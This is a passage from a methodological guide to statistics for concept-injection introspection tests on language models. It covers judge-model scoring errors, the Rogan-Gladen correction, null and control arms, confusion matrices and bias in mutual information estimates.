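A strict rule can instead reject good answers. With "secrecy" injected, Opus 4.1 reported a thought about "concealment, hiddenness, or privacy", which describes secrecy well without using the word. A tester who wants to claim that a model can't name a concept should therefore show that the score stays low under a lenient rule too, after accounting for the score expected by chance under that rule.

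Under the third rule, the judge should record both its verdict and the concept the model named. The tester can then rescore every trial under a looser or stricter standard without running the judge again, and count how often each default answer appears.

In a prefilled test, the judge should see only the words the model wrote, because the prefill already contains a claim of detection. The judge also shouldn't be told whether a concept was injected. Its instructions should tell it to ignore fluency, because a vivid, confident description of an apple is still a wrong answer when the injected concept is "silk".

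### How well automatic scoring agrees with people

The researchers behind *Did I See It or Think It?* checked their scoring against a person. One of them labelled 307 pairs of concept and answer without seeing any automatic scores, and judged 83 to be matches and 224 not. They then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is more informative than raw agreement when most answers are wrong. A scorer that rejected everything would agree with the person on 73% of these pairs but have a kappa of 0.

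| Scoring method | Kappa against human labels |
|---|---|
| Exact word match | 0.92 |
| Judge model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (231 pairs) | 0.95 |
| Judge model, gpt-oss-20b (164 pairs) | 0.93 |
| Embedding match, MiniLM | 0.65 |

MiniLM is a small model that turns text into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers counted an answer as a match if its embedding was closer to the target than to any of the 149 other concepts. This was so lenient because every answer has to be closest to one of the 150 concepts. If "loyalty" is closest to "dog", the researchers would count it as naming a dog.

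The published precision and recall imply that exact matching wrongly accepted about one of the 224 non-matching pairs, compared with about 45 for MiniLM. Exact matching's mistakes were mostly missed matches, such as rejecting "cacti" for "cactus".

Kappa doesn't separate false matches from misses, which is a problem when the true rate is close to zero. If the 231 pairs had about the same mix of answers as the full audit, a kappa of 0.95 means four or five disagreements. In 300 trials where the model never names the concept, the judge would add about eight false hits if all of these disagreements were false matches, and none if all were misses. A tester should therefore publish the counts of both kinds of error.

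### Why judge errors matter most near zero

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it marks correct, and specificity is the share of all other answers that it rejects.

Suppose a judge has a specificity of 99%, and the model names the concept on none of 300 trials. The judge will still mark three answers correct on average, and it has a 95% chance of marking at least one correct. If the model named the concept on 30% of trials and the judge's sensitivity were 90%, the judge would count about 81 real hits and two false ones, so the false hits would barely change the measured rate. If the model named it on only 1% of trials, the judge would count about three real hits and three false ones.

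Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For a judge with these error rates, the changeover comes at a true rate of about 9%, so nearly every result of interest here lies where the raw score is too high. They recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

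$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The numerator subtracts the false hits expected if every answer were wrong. Dividing by the denominator corrects for misses and for the fact that only wrong answers can produce false hits.

When the observed rate is low, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. The following values are for six reported hits in 300 trials (2%) and a sensitivity of 90%.

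| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.2% |
| 99.5% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 1.1% |
| 98% | 0% |
| 97% | −1.1% |

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible, whenever the observed rate is below the judge's false-positive rate. The tester can report zero instead, but should also give the uncorrected figure.

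Testers rarely know a judge's specificity to within a percentage point. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction for a judge that decided whether comments from two peer reviews were similar. The judge had correctly rejected 91 of 94 pairs in a labelled sample, a specificity of 96.8%. With only three errors in the sample, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. In an injection test with 300 trials and no real hits, a rate in that range would produce between 2 and 27 false hits.

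Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes this uncertainty. For the six hits in 300 trials, with a specificity of 99% estimated from 100 labelled wrong answers, the corrected rate is 1.1% and its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. The 100 labels contribute more of that error than the 300 trials do. Uncertainty about sensitivity contributes almost nothing because there are so few correct answers to miss. When the rate is near zero, human labels are therefore most useful on wrong answers.

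A judge that made no errors in the labelled sample could still make errors on other answers. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts before calculating the interval, so 100 correct rejections out of 100 become 101 out of 102, or 99.0%.

When hits are rare, it is simpler to have a person read all of them. Reading six answers takes a few minutes and removes the judge's false positives without any formula. The reader shouldn't know which trials had an injection, and should check the hits from every condition.

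Checking the answers that the judge accepted won't reveal the correct ones it rejected. These misses matter most for a claim that a model can't name a concept, because a judge that rejects correct answers makes that claim look true. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults in conversations with transaction agents and reported none on one dataset. The paper concludes that a rate near zero from such a judge is weak evidence of the true rate. If a model named the concept ten times, a judge that recognizes 20% of correct answers would miss all ten about 11% of the time. To look for misses, the tester can search every rejected answer for the target word and have a person read a random sample of the rest.

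#### Judge errors can differ between conditions

A judge may also make more mistakes under one condition than under another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures this with $J$, the denominator of the correction, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, $J$ was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Fiedler found that using one set of error rates for two models can reverse the sign of the estimated difference between them, while the interval around it suggests high confidence.

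The same thing can happen between two sets of trials, or arms, on a single model. *Did I See It or Think It?* tested Gemma-3-27B with the same injections under two prompts, one asking about injected thoughts and the other asking only for the first word that came to mind.

| Scoring method | Asked about injected thoughts | Asked for the first word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 31.3% | 3.3% | 28.0 points |
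| Judge model | 33.3% | 5.3% | 28.0 points |
| MiniLM | 34.7% | 15.3% | 19.4 points |

MiniLM was only slightly more lenient than the judge under the first prompt, but its rate was nearly three times the judge's under the second, where the model produced more loose associations. The researchers therefore report exact or judged scores for the second prompt.

The judge's error rate could also differ between injected trials and a null arm, in which the tester scores answers against a concept that wasn't injected. Injected answers often contain the target word in a loop or a digression, which gives the judge more chances to make a false match. If specificity were 98% on the injected arm and 99.7% on the null arm, 300 trials in each would produce about six false hits in the injected arm and one in the null arm, even if the model never named the concept. The tester should label a sample from each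 arm and estimate the judge's errors separately.

### Choosing the denominator

After classifying every response, the tester has to decide which responses to count in the denominator. Suppose 200 injected trials produce 2 correct names, 78 wrong names and 120 empty answers.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate over all trials | 2 / 200 | 1% |
| Rate over valid responses | 2 / 80 | 2.5% |
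| Lower bound, if every empty trial would have been wrong | 2 / 200 | 1% |
| Upper bound, if every empty trial would have been correct | (2 + 120) / 200 | 61% |

The rate over all trials describes what someone would see if they ran this injection and asked the question. It also suits a claim that a model can name concepts, because counting unreadable answers as failures makes the claim harder to support. Macar and colleagues instruct their judge to answer "no" for incoherent or missing replies, and *Did I See It or Think It?* also counts malformed answers as failures.

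Counting empty answers as wrong makes it too easy to conclude that the model can't name the concept. The model would score 0% if the injection silenced it on every trial, just as it would if it answered fluently but was always wrong.

The rate over valid responses measures how often a readable answer is correct. It estimates what the model would have said on the other trials only if the missing answers are a random sample of all answers, as they might be after a server fault. Lederman and Mahowald use this kind of denominator for their detection rates because they consider incoherent replies uninformative about introspection. That is reasonable, but they kept injection strengths at which as few as 5% of replies were coherent, which is about 41 replies for 821 concepts. Their highest identification rate for Qwen3-235B came at layer 70, in the middle of a range where coherence fell sharply,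 and it would be lower as a share of all trials.

These bounds are appropriate when the tester wants to know what the model would have answered on every trial but doesn't know why some answers are missing. They make no assumption about the missing trials, so they can be too wide to support any conclusion, as they are here. If the tester had set a margin of 5%, two correct answers in 200 trials would keep the upper bound within it only if no more than eight answers were missing, and this test has 120 empty trials. Sampling error would widen the range further.

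The same calculation applies to garbled and cut-off answers, and to off-task ones if the tester can't tell what the model would have said if it had addressed the question. Wrong names and denials don't count as missing, because the model answered.

If too many answers are missing, it is better to change the length limit, answer format or injection strength and rerun the whole set than to repeat only the blank trials until the model answers, because repeating them selects for whatever allows an answer.

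### Why discarding unreadable answers can bias a comparison

Dropping unreadable answers can bias the comparison even if it is done in both arms, because the injection itself affects which answers are readable. The trials left in the injected arm may therefore involve different concepts from those left in the null arm.

Suppose a tester injects 200 concepts once each, half with strong vectors and half with weak ones. If every answer were readable, the model would name 20 of the strong concepts and none of the weak ones, or 10% overall. But the strong vectors garble 90% of their trials, leaving ten readable answers, of which two are correct. All 100 weak trials are readable and wrong. The rate over valid responses, which excludes garbled answers, is then 2/110, or 1.8%. If the null arm scores 2% by luck, the tester will conclude that the model can't name the concepts, because the filter has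 removed most of the trials on which it could.

The bias can also go the other way. Suppose four answers in each arm of 200 are correct by luck, and the injection garbles 150 answers that would otherwise have been wrong. The share of valid answers that are correct is then 8% in the injected arm and 2% in the null arm, although both arms have the same number of correct answers.

Testers can avoid this problem by filtering on something fixed before the injection. They can drop concepts that the model misunderstands without any injection, or use separate trials to choose an injection strength that leaves most answers readable. They then keep every trial in the main test. They also need to check separately whether the model still works normally when it gives readable answers.

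The tester should also report the valid-response rate for every arm. The earlier example looks quite different when compared with a null arm in which 196 of 200 responses are valid and two are correct.

| | Injected arm | Null arm |
|---|---|---|
| Valid responses | 80 of 200 (40%) | 196 of 200 (98%) |
| Correct, over all trials | 1% | 1% |
| Correct, over valid responses | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Bounds | 1% to 61% | 1% to 3% |

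A tester who reported only the first rate would find no difference between the arms, while one who reported only the second would find that the injection more than doubled the score. The two rates disagree because the arms have different valid-response rates. Based on the bounds, the difference could be anywhere from −2 to +60 points.

A control arm can mislead for the same reason. In one experiment from *Did I See It or Think It?*, Gemma-3-27B reported 34.7% of concept injections and no random directions of the same relative strength. But at most 2% of its answers under the random directions (three in 150) were well formed, so it had almost no opportunity to report them, and the zero is weak evidence that it ignores random disturbance.

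## Building null arms and measuring the floor

A model with no information about the injected concept will still sometimes name it, and the rate at which it does so is the floor. The floor depends on which concepts the tester injects and which words the model produces most often, so a score of 2% can be well above the floor in one test and well below it in another. The tester can calculate some of the floor in advance but has to measure the rest with null arms, which are trials scored against a concept that the tester did not inject.

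### The chance match rate

Let $p(c)$ be the share of trials on which concept $c$ is the target, and $q(c)$ the share on which an uninformed model answers $c$. The model is right by luck when the two coincide. An uninformed model's answer doesn't depend on the target, so the probability that both are $c$ is the product $p(c)\,q(c)$. Adding up over all concepts gives

$$\text{floor} = \sum_c p(c)\,q(c)$$

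Suppose a model answers "apple" on 75% of trials, whatever the tester injects.

| Targets | Floor |
|---|---|
| "Apple" is one of 50 equally frequent targets | 1.5% from "apple", and up to 0.5% from the other answers |
| "Apple" is the only target | 75% |
| "Apple" is not among the 50 targets | Between 0% and 0.5% |

A tester who studied "apple" alone would see the model name it three times out of four, even if the injection did nothing.

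If a closed list has $k$ options and each is the target equally often, every $p(c)$ is $1/k$. The floor is then $1/k$ times the sum of all the $q(c)$, which is 1 because the model always picks something from the list. The floor is therefore $1/k$ however the model's answers are distributed across the options. In an open test with exact matching, some answers fall outside the set of targets, so the floor is at most $1/k$. The targets have to be balanced among the trials that the tester counts, and discarding unreadable answers can upset that balance.

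The model's preferences cancel only in the overall score, so the floor for a single concept $c$ is $q(c)$. If the model above spreads its other answers evenly over a list of 50, the floor is 75% for "apple" and about 0.5% for each of the rest. A naming rate of 20% would be far below the floor for "apple" and about 40 times the floor for "bread". Zou and colleagues reduced this problem in their localisation test by screening the candidate tokens and keeping sets in which the model had no strong preference for any position.

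Lenient scoring raises the floor. Let $m(a,c)$ be 1 if the scorer accepts answer $a$ for target $c$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{floor} = \sum_c \sum_a p(c)\,q(a)\,m(a,c)$$

The judge described earlier accepts "apple" for "fruit", "juice", "lemon" and "cherry". If those four are among 50 targets and "apple" isn't, a model that says "apple" 75% of the time has a floor of at least 6% under this judge, compared with at most 0.5% under exact matching.

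### Default answers

Qwen3-235B comes close to the imaginary model. Lederman and Mahowald found that 74.8% of its wrong identifications were "apple". "Apple" was also the most common wrong answer in Llama-3.1-405B, at 21.3%. "Dog" came second in Qwen (6.0%) and third in Llama (5.0%).

These are shares of the wrong names, not of all replies. If they come from the full sweep of 61,575 injected trials, Qwen answered "apple" on about 6% of trials, because it usually denied an injection, gave a vague answer or produced unusable text. The tester should therefore calculate $q$ with the same denominator as the score. With "apple" as one of 50 targets, a 75% preference adds 1.5 percentage points to the floor, while a 6% preference adds about 0.1.

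A model's default answer is hard to guess without running the test. Word frequency is a poor guide, since "apple" makes up only 0.003% of the words in the subtitle corpus that Lederman and Mahowald consulted. Simple prompts are not much better. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", but 2.4% when asked to "Pick a random word". Llama's top answer to "Name a word" is "Cloud", and it gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01%, yet "apple" was its most common wrong answer under injection.

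Qwen's wrong answers were more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts, even after Lederman and Mahowald removed every answer of "apple". Concrete everyday targets are therefore likely to have higher floors than abstract ones. The same model could also have different floors on different concept lists, because the 150 concepts in *Did I See It or Think It?* include "apple" and "dog", while Lindsey's original 50 words include neither.

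### What each arm rules out

The table lists the main controls. The first four are null arms and measure the floor. In the last two, the tester injects the scored concept but changes the question, so these controls measure other routes to the same answer.

| Arm | What it rules out if the real trials score higher | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No injection, with an assigned target | The prompt alone produces the answers | The injection may change the default answer |
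| Shuffled labels | Default answers or lenient scoring produce the matches | The vector may supply its own word |
| Random direction of equal length | Any disturbance of that length has the same effect | Equal length doesn't guarantee an equal effect |
| A different real concept | Any concept vector has the same effect | The vector may supply its own word |
| Same injection, no question about thoughts | Ordinary steering accounts for the naming | The two prompts may differ in other ways |
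| Same injection, unrelated factual questions | The injection pushes all answers toward "yes" | Whether the model can name the concept |

#### No injection

In the simplest arm, the tester runs the prompt without an injection, assigns each trial a target as if there had been one, and scores the answer against it. When asked an open question, most chat models deny an injection. Lederman and Mahowald's two models reported none in 30 and 50 clean trials. Such results put an upper limit on the false alarm rate, which gets tighter with more trials, but they don't show which word the model would give if it had to name one. A prefill makes the arm much more informative about naming.

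Results from the base version of Gemma3-27B, which has not been trained as a chat assistant, show why this arm is necessary. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that the base model reported an injection on 39.5% to 41.7% of injected trials at strengths up to 4. This is close to the chat version's rate at strength 4, but the base model also reported an injection on 42.3% of clean trials. Its "yes" answers therefore gave no evidence that it could tell the two kinds of trial apart.

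False alarms matter for naming too, because a model that says "yes" freely gets more chances to name something. Macar and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with public checkpoints from each stage of training. One version, trained only to imitate preferred answers, had a detection rate 13.5 percentage points below its false-alarm rate, yet it both detected and correctly named 4.6% of the injected concepts. The official checkpoint trained on pairs of better and worse answers did so for only 3.5%, although its detection rate was 9.8 points above its false-alarm rate. A tester who counted only correct names would have wrongly ranked the first version as the better detector.

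Clean trials also need to match the injected trials in everything except the injection. InternVL3.5-8B, a text-and-image model, reported an injected thought on all 150 clean trials with a picture of an object. It reported none on clean trials with the plain grey image used in the main injection trials, so the rate from object pictures is the wrong baseline for those injections.

If the model always writes its most probable next token, repeating a clean trial with the same prompt gives the same answer every time, so 100 repetitions contain no more information than one. The tester then has to vary the prompt or the input, or sample the answers.

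#### Shuffled labels

An injection can change the model's default answer without giving it any information about the concept. Suppose a model never says "dog" on clean trials but says it on 6% of trials under any strong injection. A tester who injects only the dog vector will see 6% correct answers, compared with a floor of zero on clean trials, and may conclude that the model sometimes identifies the concept.

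Shuffling the labels avoids this mistake when the test includes many concepts, and it needs no new trials. The tester keeps the answers from the injected trials, randomly reassigns the targets among them, and rescores them. The answers still reflect everything the injection did to the model, including odd wording that might mislead a judge, but the shuffle breaks the link between each answer and its target. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the match rate is exactly $\sum_c p(c)\,q(c)$, with $q$ taken from injected trials.

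Some testers score each answer only against a concept that they did not inject on that trial. This sets the floor too low if the model can identify some of the injected concepts. On a balanced list of $k$ options, a model that is right on a share $a$ of trials will match a randomly chosen wrong target at the rate $(1-a)/(k-1)$. For nine options and 50% accuracy, that is 6.25%, while the floor is 11.1%. When accuracy is close to chance, the two figures are nearly equal.

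Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared measured floors with the nominal chance rate in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to find which of nine sentences had received an injection, so chance was 11.1%. In a network with untrained weights, the probe scored 37.2% at one injection strength and 30.5% at a lower one. With shuffled labels, it scored 11.3% and 10.1%. In another experiment on untrained networks, it scored 11.5% and 10.9% on runs without an injection.

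When Rubin and colleagues repeated the second experiment on trained networks, the probe's floor, its score on uninjected runs, was unexpectedly high. They could not explain the result, so they drew no conclusion about how training changes the signal. They were right to hold back, because whatever raised the floor may also have raised the score on injected runs.

#### Random directions

A model may respond to any disturbance of its activations, whatever the disturbance represents. To test this, the tester replaces the concept vector with a random direction of equal length. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did this across 16 prompts, nine concepts and ten random seeds. On average, concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 21.1 percentage points, and random directions raised it by 0.24 points. On one prompt, however, random directions raised it by 10.9 points and concept vectors by 45.1.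 The difference was still large, but a tester who used only that prompt would have needed the random-direction arm to interpret the 45.1-point rise.

In other settings, subtracting the null arm removes the whole effect. *Did I See It or Think It?* added concept vectors computed from text to the tokens that represent an image in Gemma-3-27B. At high strength, the model reported an injected thought on 50% of trials, compared with 49% for random directions. It never named the target concept as either a thought or a visible object, so the injection had worked only as noise.

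A random vector may not affect the model as much as a concept vector of the same length. In a space of 5,376 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with any given concept vector by only about 1.4% of its length, so it may miss most of the directions the model uses. It may also damage the model more than a concept vector does, as in the arm described earlier where at most 2% of the answers were well formed.

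*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) adjusts the strength of random directions until they change the model's next-token probabilities as much as the real intervention does, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. This adjustment worked for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but not for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Qwen's reports did not distinguish the real intervention from a random one with an equal effect. Testers should run both length-matched and effect-matched controls where possible, because the two address different objections.

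#### A different real concept

A random direction is an unusual input, and it may lack effects that real concept vectors share. The tester can check for such effects by injecting "music" and counting how often the model answers "bread". If all concepts go through the same test, shuffling the labels of the existing trials gives the same comparison. The tester needs new trials when studying one concept alone, or when each target has its own list of options, because the list for "music" may not include "bread".

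*Did I See It or Think It?* reports an experiment outside the naming task, in which Gemma was shown photographs and asked whether they contained an absent object. Without an injection, Gemma said yes on 7% of photographs. Injecting the object's concept raised this to between 12% and 19%, but an unrelated concept or a random direction raised it by a similar amount, so the increase wasn't specific to the object. When Gemma was asked for a caption instead, injecting the object's concept at the image tokens made it mention the object in 87% of captions, while the unrelated concept and the random direction never did.

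As a related control for localisation, Zou and colleagues wrote the concept word into the text at one of the ten positions and injected nothing. The models were poor at identifying that position, so they weren't simply reporting where a concept appeared in the prompt.

#### The same injection with a different question

The null arms do not rule out that a bread vector makes the model say "bread" whatever it is asked. To measure this, the tester keeps the injection running and asks for a word without mentioning thoughts, as the first-word prompt in *Did I See It or Think It?* does. If the model names the concept as often as it does when asked about its thoughts, this general effect of the vector could explain its correct answers.

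This comparison depends on the wording of both prompts. Steering is less likely to change the answer when a prompt has a strong default. Qwen, for example, answers "apple" 97% of the time after "Name a word". Such a default could keep the steering-only rate low even if the vector strongly promotes its own word. Testing several wordings would show how much the comparison varies. Each wording needs its own shuffled labels, since each may have a different floor.

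Unrelated factual questions can check for a general shift toward "yes", but they can miss it when the model is already certain that the answer is "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured a rise in the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%, an increase of about 4.4 in log-odds. If that probability had started at 0.001%, the same increase in log-odds would have raised it to only about 0.08%, a change that a tester could easily miss.

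The measured shift depended heavily on the question. Questions with clear answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. Open questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, shifted by up to 8.0 points, and questions that the model found confusing shifted by up to 25.8. The introspection question shifted more than these under the best comparable prompt, by 39.1 points, but the confusing questions shifted more than it did under several other prompts. It is therefore better to choose control questions whose starting probability of "yes" is similar to the introspection question's, or to compare log-odds.

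Lederman and Mahowald also used a control question about injected thoughts. They showed each model a transcript of the injection conversation and asked whether the other model in it had received an injected thought. The transcript gave no evidence either way. At many layers, the injected model said yes about as often as it did when asked about its own state. Detections at those layers are weak evidence of introspection, even if the model still correctly answers no when asked whether humans can breathe underwater.

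### The controls in a single experiment

*Did I See It or Think It?* ran nearly all of these arms on the same models. On each trial, the model saw an image and filled in three fields: the main object it saw, whether the researchers had injected a thought, and one word for that thought. In the main condition, the image was plain grey. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection and named the concept without also reporting that it saw the concept in the image.

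The researchers used 50 concepts to choose the layer and strength. For Gemma-3-27B, they chose layer 37 of 62 and a vector one fifth as long as the activation. The results below cover all 150 concepts, with exact matching for the real trials and the steering-only arm.

| Gemma-3-27B | Trials | Reports an injection | Names the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept injected | 150 | 44.7% | 31.3% |
| No injection | 972 | 0.3% (3 trials) | Not scored |
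| Random direction | 150 | 0% | 0% |
| Answers scored against an unrelated concept | 150 | Not scored | 0% |
| Same injection, asked for the first word | 150 | Not scored | 3.3% |
| Same injection, false factual questions | 100 | 0% answered "yes" | Not scored |

Gemma gave the right word on 47 of 150 trials (31.3%) when asked about thoughts. With 150 equally frequent targets, the floor can't exceed 0.7% under exact matching. Steering alone is a more demanding comparison. When asked for the first word that came to mind, Gemma gave the right word on 5 trials, so ordinary steering under that prompt accounts for only a small part of its score. Choosing the best layer and strength also explains little of the gap, since under the more lenient scoring the rate was 38.0% on the 50 concepts used for that choice and 33.0% on the other 100.

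Gemma's score fell to zero when the researchers moved the question about injection ahead of the question about the image, and also when they used an introduction adapted from Lindsey's. Since the wording of the introspection prompt can change the score this much, a single steering-only prompt is a weak basis for comparison. The researchers also selected the layer and strength for the introspection task and didn't look for the best setting for steering alone. Both choices could make the gap larger than it would be with other prompts and settings, though they would have to account for a large fall, from 31.3% to 3.3%.

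The other models gave very different results.

| Model | Detects a concept | Detects a random direction | Names the concept | Names it under steering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 0% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (50 concepts) | 28.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
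| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 21.3% | 5.3% | Did not follow the format |

Qwen3-VL-8B detected more injections than Gemma but named the concept on only 3.3% of trials. Steering alone produced the right word on 8.7% of trials, so asking about thoughts did not help the model name the concept. Without that steering-only rate, 3.3% could be read as a weak ability to identify concepts, because it is about five times the nominal chance rate of 0.7%. LLaVA's 5.3% is harder to interpret because there is no steering-only rate to compare it with. LLaVA's detection rate was also not far above its rate for random directions, so much of its detection may be a response to any disturbance.

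These naming scores can't exceed the detection rate, so Qwen3.5-4B couldn't have scored above 2.7%. Its steering-only score isn't limited this way. Qwen3-VL-8B is a better test of the comparison because its detection rate was high enough to allow many correct names.

The right baseline depends on the claim. To show that a model can introspect, a test should show that it beats steering alone, because steering is the main competing explanation. A claim that a concept is covert should instead be tested against the floor from a null arm, because a correct name still counts if it comes from steering. Qwen3-VL-8B's score is 5.4 points below its steering-only rate but at least 2.6 points above its floor. With a margin of 2 points, comparing the score with the steering-only rate would appear to support a covert concept, while comparing it with the floor would not.

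### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix shows whether a model identifies a few concepts and misses the rest, which an overall score can hide. It has one row per injected concept and one column per answer, and each cell gives the share of trials on which that injection led to that answer. Correct answers lie on the diagonal.

The columns contain the floors. If the model picks "programming" when the tester injects bread, love or fear, that column will be full all the way down. A high value on its diagonal is then less impressive. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues compare the diagonal with the column's average and call the ratio lift:

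$$\text{lift}(c) = \frac{P(\text{answer } c \mid \text{inject } c)}{P(\text{answer } c)}$$

The average in the denominator includes the concept's own row, so with nine concepts, lift can't exceed 9, even if the model never picks a concept except when the tester injects it. Removing that row gives the rate at which the model picks the concept when the tester injects one of the other eight, which is the different-concept null arm. The next table shows their results with that row removed, for the prompt that accurately describes the injection and explains how a model might access its earlier states. The figures are average probabilities with "no injection" removed from the options.

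| Concept | Probability when injected | Average over all nine rows | Probability when another concept is injected | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 35.9% | 2.3 |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 24.1% | 3.0 |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 0.6% | 8.1 |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% | 5.6% | 1.9 |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 6.6 |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 11.3% | 0.6 |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 3.4 |
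| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.1 |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 |

The diagonal averages 29.7%, against a floor of 11.1% for a balanced list of nine. Programming and truth contribute nearly three quarters of that average. The model also picks these two when the tester injects something else, so part of their success comes from the model's preferences. Love has a much lower diagonal entry, but the model almost never picks it unless the tester injects it. An answer of "love" is therefore better evidence about the injection than an answer of "programming".

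A low value on the diagonal can mean different things. "Death" is a fairly popular answer in general but becomes less likely when the tester injects death, so the vector does affect the model's answer, though it doesn't lead the model to the right option. "Bread" has a probability of 0.2% whether or not the tester injects it, so its score equals its floor. But the model picks "bread" so rarely that the list was a poor way to find out whether any information about bread was present.

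### Mutual information

Mutual information reduces the whole matrix to one number. It measures how much the answer narrows down which concept the tester injected. If $P(i,j)$ is the probability that the tester injects concept $i$ and the model answers $j$, then

$$I = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j)\,\log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

The denominator is the probability that pair would have if the injection and the answer were unrelated, calculated as the same kind of product as in the floor formula. If the two are unrelated for every pair, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the total is 0. The total is measured in bits. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so identifying one of nine equally frequent concepts takes $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits.

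Pearson-Vogel and colleagues obtained 1.05 bits for the prompt in the table. The highest value across their 24 prompts was 1.66 bits, or 52% of the maximum, which is as informative as narrowing nine concepts to about three. That value comes from the test described earlier, in which the model almost always identified programming but never cats or bread.

Those two failures alone don't prevent a high value. Suppose a model identified seven concepts perfectly and always answered "programming" for the other two. Six answers would identify the concept exactly, and "programming" would leave three possibilities. The mutual information would be 2.64 bits, only 0.53 below the maximum. Because mutual information can't show which concepts the model missed, the tester should publish the matrix as well.

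Mutual information also does not depend on whether the answers are right. A model that always answered "truth" for cats, "love" for bread, and so on through a fixed rearrangement of the list would score 3.17 bits with no correct answers, so a positive value does not show that the model can name an injected concept. The measure is still useful when the tester suspects that the injection affects the answers without making them correct. For example, a kitchen-related answer to every bread injection would add to the mutual information even though the scorer marks each one wrong.

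#### Why small samples inflate it

A tester who counts answers will almost always find some mutual information, even in a model that guesses. With ten answers per concept, one concept will get a few more "music" answers than another by luck. The formula treats these differences as real and can never return a negative value, so errors in different samples don't average out to zero. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the approximate size of the bias for a table with $r$ rows, $s$ columns and $n$ answers:

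$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2n\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

The paper uses natural logarithms, and the $\ln 2$ converts the result to bits. For nine concepts and nine answers, the numerator is 64.

| Answers per concept | Total answers | Approximate spurious information |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.51 bits |
| 50 | 450 | 0.10 bits |
| 100 | 900 | 0.05 bits |
| 500 | 4,500 | 0.01 bits |

With ten answers per concept, a model whose answers were unrelated to the injected concept would appear to provide about half a bit of information. The formula is only approximate when most cells contain one or two answers. The bias grows with the number of categories. As *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) points out, an uncorrected comparison between a coarse and a fine grouping of the same data therefore always favours the fine one. The bias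 is large in open naming, because 50 concepts and dozens of different answers can leave most cells empty.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used probabilities instead of counted answers, so the formula doesn't apply directly to their values. A similar error can still arise because their five random list orders don't fully cancel a preference for one digit. That error could not plausibly produce a diagonal value of 99.9% for programming across ten seeds. It would matter more for their weakest prompt, at 0.52 bits, where a shuffled baseline would help.

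#### Using shuffled labels as the null

Shuffling gives a baseline for mutual information, as it does for accuracy. The tester randomly reassigns the injected concepts among the answers, recalculates the mutual information, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The average of the shuffled values estimates the bias, which the tester subtracts from the original value. This also accounts for a model that uses only a few of the options, in which case the formula above would overstate the bias.

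*Information and Protein Interfaces* tests this correction on contacts between atoms in proteins, using 79 types of atom. The measured and shuffled values were both high in small samples and fell as the sample grew. The difference between them was already stable at about 8,400 contacts and close to the value measured on the full set of 156,566.

The shuffles also help show whether luck could explain the result. Suppose 90 answers give 0.70 bits, and 1,000 shuffles average 0.55 bits, with 50 of them reaching 0.70 or more. Subtracting the average leaves a corrected value of 0.15 bits. An uninformed model would score this high with a probability of about $(50+1)/(1{,}000+1)$, or 5.1%. The 1 added to each count is for the original arrangement, which is also a possible shuffle.

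The tester should shuffle only among trials that share the same model, layer, strength and prompt. Otherwise the shuffle would also remove differences between those conditions that have nothing to do with the concept. If ten bread trials use one vector and all produce "truth", the cause may be a quirk of that vector rather than anything about bread, but shuffling single answers would still make the pattern look highly significant. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues trained ten versions of each vector from different random seeds. With several versions, the tester can shuffle whole vectors, keeping each vector's answers together, and check whether different bread vectors lead to the same answer more often than vectors for different concepts do.

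## Putting bounds on rates at or near zero

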